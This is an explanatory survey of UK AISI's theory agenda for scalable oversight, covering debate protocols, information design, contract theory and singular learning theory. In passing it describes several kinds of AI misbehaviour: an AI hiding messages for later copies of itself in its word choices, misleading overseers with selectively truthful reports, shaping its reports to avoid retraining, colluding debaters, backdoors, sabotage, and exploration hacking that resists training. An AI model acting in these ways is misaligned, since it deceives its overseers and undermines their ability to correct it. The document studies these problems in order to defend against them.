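Li and colleagues prove that if human judgement is a black box, any protocol of this kind needs on the order of ρ^d human judgements to tell a true claim from a false one reliably. Their own protocol already achieves this, so cleverer rules cannot greatly reduce the number of judgements needed to check a delicate argument. The proof takes the argument's breakdown as given and assumes that no two of its smallest claims are the same. To do better, theorists would have to assume something about how human judgement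 works, and Li and colleagues doubt that theorists could go as far as the classical theorems, which in effect "read the code" of the oracle.

A different approach is to make unstable arguments stable. Engineers can build reliable computers from unreliable parts by adding redundancy, and UK AISI asked for theorems showing that arguments in ordinary language can be made reliable in a similar way. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question, or putting it to several people and taking the majority answer. This would deal with careless mistakes but not shared misconceptions. Most real arguments also have at least one fragile point, such as the initial interpretation of the question. In mathematics every step is fragile, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

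Chen, Kalai and Xi, whose work the Alignment Project supported, kept a form of stability and removed the second debater. They think it may be unrealistic to assume that one of two AIs is truthful. Their main protocols require that the result stay the same if a small share of the human judgements change, which lets the verifier rely on spot checks. If the result stays the same despite errors in 1% of the judgements, 200 random checks catch a cheating prover about 87% of the time, however long the computation is.

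Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduced the verifier's work by resetting the AI to an earlier state between questions, so it cannot adapt one answer to another. In a small test, the computation was a majority vote among up to 67 million guesses about a handwritten digit, and the verifier needed to check only about 80 of them. But the authors acknowledge that for a simple majority vote, the verifier could have managed without a prover by sampling about that many guesses. The guarantee also fails if the AI can store notes where the reset does not erase them. AI tools wrote much of the code and helped draft the paper, but the authors developed the theory themselves.

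Both single-prover papers assume that the computation is already specified and that the verifier only lacks the computing power to carry it out. This leaves out tasks that people do not know how to do at all, including many that a superintelligence would take on.

### Honest or correct?

These theorems are about correct answers, but a system can be honest and still wrong. UK AISI notes that the theorems guarantee nothing about debate's output when debate cannot establish a correct answer. If theorists could define honesty as a weaker requirement than correctness, debate might at least return the model's best guess in such cases, and perhaps require less computing power and less stability.

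Under the team's draft definition, a model is honest if no small program can tell correct completed runs of reasoning from incorrect ones noticeably better than chance, even if the program can query the model at each step. The rationale is that the right questions should reveal a lying model's information about which of its answers are false, while a model that is simply mistaken has no such information.

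The draft definition may be too strict. A model can give its best answer every time while being sure of some answers and guessing at others. A program could then use the model's confidence to pick out the answers more likely to be wrong. A better definition would probably have to account for the model's stated confidence. The 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues does not address this problem, because it too guarantees correctness.

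### What if the judge is reliably wrong?

Every protocol so far ends with a person judging a simple claim, so a debater that learns which questions people consistently get wrong can steer debates towards those questions.

Experimental results are mixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three earlier studies in which human and AI judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyse earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods work. They conclude that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

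*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. The prover's opponent may overrule the human answers to any set of questions within that fraction, so the prover wins only if its argument would survive errors in any such set. To keep the opponent consistent, the overseers save a copy of it at the start and use the copy to decide which answers to reject, resetting it each time. They also test the copy on random questions to check that it does not reject too many answers.

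Irving's main difficulty is deciding which questions the fraction refers to. People may err on only one in 1,000 of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might ask strange questions that people nearly always get wrong. Overseers could instead count errors among the questions debaters actually ask, but then they would again have to assume that the error rate is low.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, objected that nobody can measure ε on questions whose true answers are unknown. He also suggested that the opponent could overrule every human answer relevant to a dispute, because those answers are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so even a true claim might be impossible to defend. Irving replied to the first objection that larger teams of experts could check some answers. He added that developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little.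 He admitted that this "isn't amazing", since it bases the safety margin on what still lets the system make progress.

### Hidden choices, shared errors and coincidences

An AI that answers correctly can still abuse its choice among equally good answers. If there are 1,024 equally good ways to word a report, an AI could use that choice to hide a ten-bit message for a later copy of itself. UK AISI calls for "unexploitable search", a method that makes such choices random or proves that the AI is not using them. Requiring the text to match a random code would not be enough, because the AI could reword the text until it matched the code and still served the hidden purpose.

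Another problem is telling whether pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose 60 of 90 studies support a claim and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that they overturn the majority is less than one in a million. If 20 of the 60 studies use the same dataset, and that dataset has a 5% chance of being faulty, that chance rises to at least 5%. The corrected definition of stability allows for shared errors, but a judge still has to estimate how likely they are. Bowkis and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that existing oversight methods, including debate, had no good way to combine correlated evidence.

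The list also includes two conjectures from the Alignment Research Center. One is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Its computational form is that if a circuit has a property that a random circuit would almost never have, there should be a short explanation that a computer can check. Such explanations could help with AI systems whose good behaviour on a vast number of inputs would otherwise look like luck.

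The other conjecture concerns backdoors, which are secret triggers that make a model behave differently. A defender who can learn a model's normal behaviour from examples can build a clean replacement, so models that are easy to learn are also easy to defend. The conjecture is that some natural class of models is easy to defend but hard to learn, which would mean defenders might be able to protect a model they can't reproduce.

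### Negative results

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that, in the black-box setting, a prover cannot in general win a debate while hiding its supporting evidence from both the judge and the opponent.

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proved a broader limit in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025). He treats alignment as a conversation in which people and AIs must reach approximate agreement on a list of objectives. He shows that the communication required grows with the number of participants and objectives, even if every participant is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. Aligning an AI with every human value at once would therefore take a large amount of communication. The result still allows for agreement on a short list, and the team has chosen to start with a single objective, honesty.

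## What are game theorists, economists and learning theorists asked to work out?

The debate theorems describe a game with fixed rules. Outside that game, an AI may be able to choose which evidence to collect, use options its designers never thought of, or make deals with other AIs. Economists have long studied people and firms in similar positions, and UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* sets out where economic models might help with AI.

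### How truthful reports can mislead

Information design is the study of how someone can influence what others do by controlling what they learn. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run but must report the results truthfully. The judge knows that the prosecutor chose the tests to get a conviction.

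The same arithmetic applies to an AI and its overseer. Suppose 30 out of every 100 pieces of an AI's work are sound. The overseer cannot tell which, and approves any piece that is at least 50% likely to be sound. The AI's objective is to get as many approvals as possible. If it reports nothing, the overseer rejects everything, because each piece has only a 30% chance of being sound. If it reveals which pieces are sound, it gets 30 approvals.

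The AI can do better by choosing a lenient test. Its best test passes all 30 sound pieces and 30 of the 70 unsound ones. Half of the 60 pieces that pass are sound, so the overseer approves all 60. No test can get more approvals, because at least half of the approved work must be sound and only 30 pieces are sound.

The overseer gains nothing from these reports. Approving the 60 pieces lets through 30 unsound ones, and rejecting everything would also have led to 30 mistakes, by turning away the 30 sound pieces. A rule against lying would not have helped, because every report was true.

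UK AISI asks whether overseers could get more information from such an AI, perhaps by limiting the form of its reports. Making the reports shorter would not work alone, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender never needs to send more than a recommendation, here "pass" or "fail". A stricter standard would work if the overseer could commit to it. If the overseer approved only work at least 90% likely to be sound, the AI's best test would pass the 30 sound pieces and about three unsound ones. But the overseer would then have to reject work that was 80% likely to be sound, and would be tempted to make exceptions.

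Kamenica and Gentzkow also found that bringing the two sides' goals closer can reduce how much the sender reveals. A partly aligned AI might therefore be less informative than a less aligned one. UK AISI wants to know how far such results depend on the model's assumptions, such as that the overseer reasons perfectly. The model also assumes that the sender cannot hide or distort a result, which may not be true of an AI.

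In standard models, the sender has fixed goals, but an overseer who dislikes an AI's reports can retrain it and change its goals. An AI that knows this may choose its reports partly to avoid retraining. UK AISI asks how that would affect debate. Economists have models of imperfect recall, in which a player cannot tell which stage of a game it has reached. These may suit an AI that is unsure whether it is still in training.

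Forecasts can also change what they predict. If an AI reports that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. An AI rewarded for accuracy would then have a reason to favour self-fulfilling forecasts. UK AISI asks what developers should reward in such cases.

### Rewarding an AI whose options are unknown

Robust mechanism design is the search for rules that work even when their designer knows little about the players. This is attractive for alignment because developers cannot list everything a more capable AI will be able to do. UK AISI starts from Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), in which an employer pays a worker according to output. The employer cannot see what the worker does and knows only some of the worker's options. Carroll judges each contract by the worst average result it could produce.

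Suppose the worker receives a third of the output, and the employer knows of one option that would earn the worker 400 on average. The worker will choose another option only if it earns them at least as much on average. Since the employer keeps twice what the worker gets, the employer will get at least 800 on average.

A bonus protects the employer less. Suppose the known option produces 2,400 half the time and nothing otherwise. A bonus of 800 for reaching 1,200 would also earn the worker 400 on average and leave the employer 800. But the worker may have another option that produces exactly 1,200 slightly more than half the time. The worker would earn a little more by taking it, and the employer's average would fall to about 200.

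Carroll proves that the best guarantee always comes from a linear contract, one that pays a fixed share of output. The employer knows only the minimum that the worker can earn, and because the worker's pay is a fixed share of output, this also sets a minimum for what the employer keeps. The proof does not cover contracts chosen at random. Carroll suspected that these could guarantee more, and economists later showed that they can.

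In Carroll's basic model, the worst the worker can do is produce nothing. UK AISI does not want to assume this about an AI, which might commit sabotage. Suppose one option produces 3,000 nine times out of ten and otherwise causes a loss of a million. A worker who gets a third of the output, and whose pay cannot fall below zero, would earn 900 on average from this option and prefer it to a safe one that pays 400. The employer would lose about 98,000 on average.

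Carroll's mathematics works when the worker can cause losses, but only if the contract also pays the worker a share of the damage avoided. Such a contract is no use to the employer when the possible damage is large. Suppose the worker could cause a loss of a million, and the best known option produces 1,200 at a cost to the worker of 100. The best linear contract would pay the worker about 10,000 for an ordinary result and guarantee only that the employer's average loss stayed below about 19,000, so the employer would do better to hire nobody. Carroll also warns that the model does not suit cases where the worker could gain a lot from bad behaviour, such as stealing all the output.

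UK AISI asks which rules best balance an AI's usefulness against the chance of severe harm. One possibility is to train the AI to care little about the future. It would then have less reason to gather power for later use, but might also be less useful on long projects.

### Agents that read one another's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. So both betray, although both would be better off if they cooperated. The result can change if the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program can cooperate if the other program is identical to it, and betray otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to a different program, because the other would then betray.

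Game theorists often rule out equilibria that depend on threats a player would not want to carry out when the time came. A program can commit to such a threat if the other players can read its code, so UK AISI asks which kinds of equilibrium apply to AIs.

Visible code may also make collusion easier, which matters for debate because both debaters may be copies of one model. If one debater's gain is always the other's loss, collusion cannot raise both scores, but the copies might still collude if they had a goal other than their scores, such as hiding a flaw from the judge. UK AISI wants a precise definition of how independent the AIs in such a method must be.

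### Does training reach the equilibrium?

The economists' models mostly describe what skilful players would do, while a trained AI does what its training taught it. Resolution warns that debate is useless if safe equilibria exist but practical training cannot reach them.

The convex proofs do not cover neural networks, so training may stop at a local equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing its strategy slightly but one could gain from a very different strategy. In UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, the team asks whether theorists can detect this. Training two debaters together is also difficult because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. They may cycle through the same strategies, like rock-paper-scissors players who always switch to whatever beats the opponent's last move.

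Buhl and colleagues offer some evidence that training could find the right equilibrium, but they call it weak. Computers can quickly solve games like prover-estimator debate if every situation can be listed in a table, but a debate in ordinary language is far too large for that. A model may also know something only because it has seen many examples, and turning that knowledge into explicit arguments could take very long debates.

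The model may also interfere with its own training. Reinforcement learning, which is used to train debaters, strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, but only if the model tries it. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain behaviour so that training never reinforces it, as when a debater holds back winning arguments. An equilibrium theorem applies only if no alternative strategy would earn the debater more, but training compares only the strategies the debater has tried. Training can therefore appear to have finished while a better strategy is still available, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing about the model.

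In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back in this way and found that the models could resist later training. They also showed that current models sometimes reason about doing the same when they know enough about their training.

Buhl and colleagues suggest several checks. Developers could let a trusted model make many attempts at a task and keep the best, to estimate what more exploration should achieve. They could also freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. None of these checks is a guarantee yet, and Buhl and colleagues expect developers to need new ways of looking inside the model.

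### What singular learning theory measures

One candidate is singular learning theory, which studies how far a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can move without worsening its performance. Its main measure is the local learning coefficient, written λ (lambda).

Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, both zero after training. If its error is u² + v², changing either parameter increases the error. The settings that keep the error below some small limit form a disc, and making the limit 100 times smaller makes the disc's area 100 times smaller. If the error is (u + v)² instead, the parameters can change by equal amounts in opposite directions without affecting the error. The acceptable settings then form a strip, and the same change in the limit makes its area only 10 times smaller.

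In general, the volume of acceptable settings shrinks in proportion to the limit raised to the power λ. The disc has λ = 1 and the strip has λ = ½. A lower λ means that the data constrain the model's parameters less, so λ is a rough measure of how many directions the parameters cannot move in.

In the theory's idealised learner, a solution with a low coefficient λ has an advantage, but a more complex and more accurate solution can overtake it as data accumulate, sometimes suddenly. UK AISI asks whether changes in λ could warn developers that a model's abilities or honesty are about to change. Real training differs from the idealised version, so this needs testing.

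A susceptibility measures how some aspect of a model would respond to slightly more training data of a certain kind. Researchers can estimate one without retraining the model by sampling many parameter settings close to the trained ones and checking whether the quantity of interest rises and falls with the error on a training example. The susceptibility is χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L), where φ is the quantity of interest, ℓ is the error on the example, L is the average error, and Cov (covariance) measures how much two things vary together. If φ is itself a kind of error and χ is negative, giving the example more weight should reduce φ.

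The team hopes to use this to find out what data would bring out bad behaviour that a model does not normally show. Buhl and colleagues also suggest looking for extra data that would have an unusually large effect on the reward, which could be a sign of exploration hacking. Resolution expects the theory to show when and where to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for, which scalable oversight would have to supply.

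### Results on language models

The first tests used very small models. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a language model with three million parameters. Susceptibilities separated parts of the model that researchers already knew had different functions, including the parts that continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (*Towards Spectroscopy*, 2026) then used Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model from a widely studied family. They grouped 780,000 pieces of text by how the model responded to them and found 510 clusters with recognisable meanings, such as sentence endings or brackets in mathematical functions. Half of these matched features found by another common method, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The method therefore detects real patterns, but mostly in grammar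 and formatting, which are very different from honesty.

*Patterning* (2026) reversed the procedure by using susceptibilities to choose training data that would change a model in a desired way. Its experiments used small models, but in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied the idea at Resolution to a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, which has nine billion parameters. Reward models score other models' answers during training, and they often give higher scores to long answers with elaborate formatting. This one learned from about 74,500 pairs of answers. The researchers estimated how each pair contributed to this bias, reweighted the pairs and retrained the model.

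Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the wrong answer was longer or more elaborately formatted, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when style favoured the right answer, so the overall score hardly changed. Most of the improvement was on chat questions, with almost none on coding. The same weights also reduced the bias in versions of Gemma with two billion and 27 billion parameters, and worked partially on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

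The new weights also had a serious side effect on sensitive questions that a model should answer, where accuracy in the easy cases fell from 96% to 52%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the link with a further experiment. This is useful evidence that the method can help researchers explain its failures. However, they used the same benchmark to define the bias and to measure the improvement. Exploration hacking would be harder to correct, because developers would not have a benchmark for a strategy they had never seen.

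Exploration hacking also occurs in reinforcement learning, where a model's behaviour changes the data it learns from. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends singular learning theory to this setting and suggests measuring how a model responds to changes in the reward or the starting situation.

The least favourable evidence comes from outside the group that developed these methods. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested the learning coefficient on Pythia-1B. They disabled each of the model's 144 components separately to see which ones it used to match brackets, and compared the results with each component's estimated coefficient. The correlation was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text, although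 they had not worked out how the model handled those.

Ji and colleagues also found that the usual way of sampling nearby settings moved each parameter by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples were not really nearby. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, almost all of the estimate came from the ordinary curvature of the error, which researchers can measure without singular learning theory. Susceptibilities rely on the same kind of sampling. This criticism applies less to the Gemma result, because Wang and colleagues retrained the model and measured what changed.

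### What can be done about the remaining errors?

Even if training reaches the equilibrium, the theorem allows a small share of errors. Buhl and colleagues would continue training after deployment to keep that share from growing. They estimate that part of the total harm comes from adapting to new tasks and grows with the square root of the number of actions, so 100 times as many actions would cause 10 times as much of this harm. The rest comes from errors that the original training allowed, and grows in direct proportion to the number of actions. Continued training therefore limits the harm from adapting but does not remove the original errors.

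Developers could instead judge candidate actions before the AI takes any of them. Buhl and colleagues hope that generating many candidates would reduce the harm further, but they do not expect this alone to make high-stakes use safe.

An AI could also abstain when it is unsure or when an answer might be dangerous. Prover-estimator debate does something similar by giving no answer when an argument is unstable. Abstaining makes the AI less useful, and its overseers learn less about the hardest cases, which then drop out of its training. UK AISI wants methods that let an AI abstain while still limiting the total harm and teaching the overseers as much as possible. Abstaining works only if the AI recognises its uncertainty and is willing to act on it.

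UK AISI also suggests averaging over many outputs rather than relying on one. Suppose five copies of a model answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 questions, but if all five make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong 1% of the time. Averaging is also harder for complex work, because there is no obvious way to average five different computer programs.
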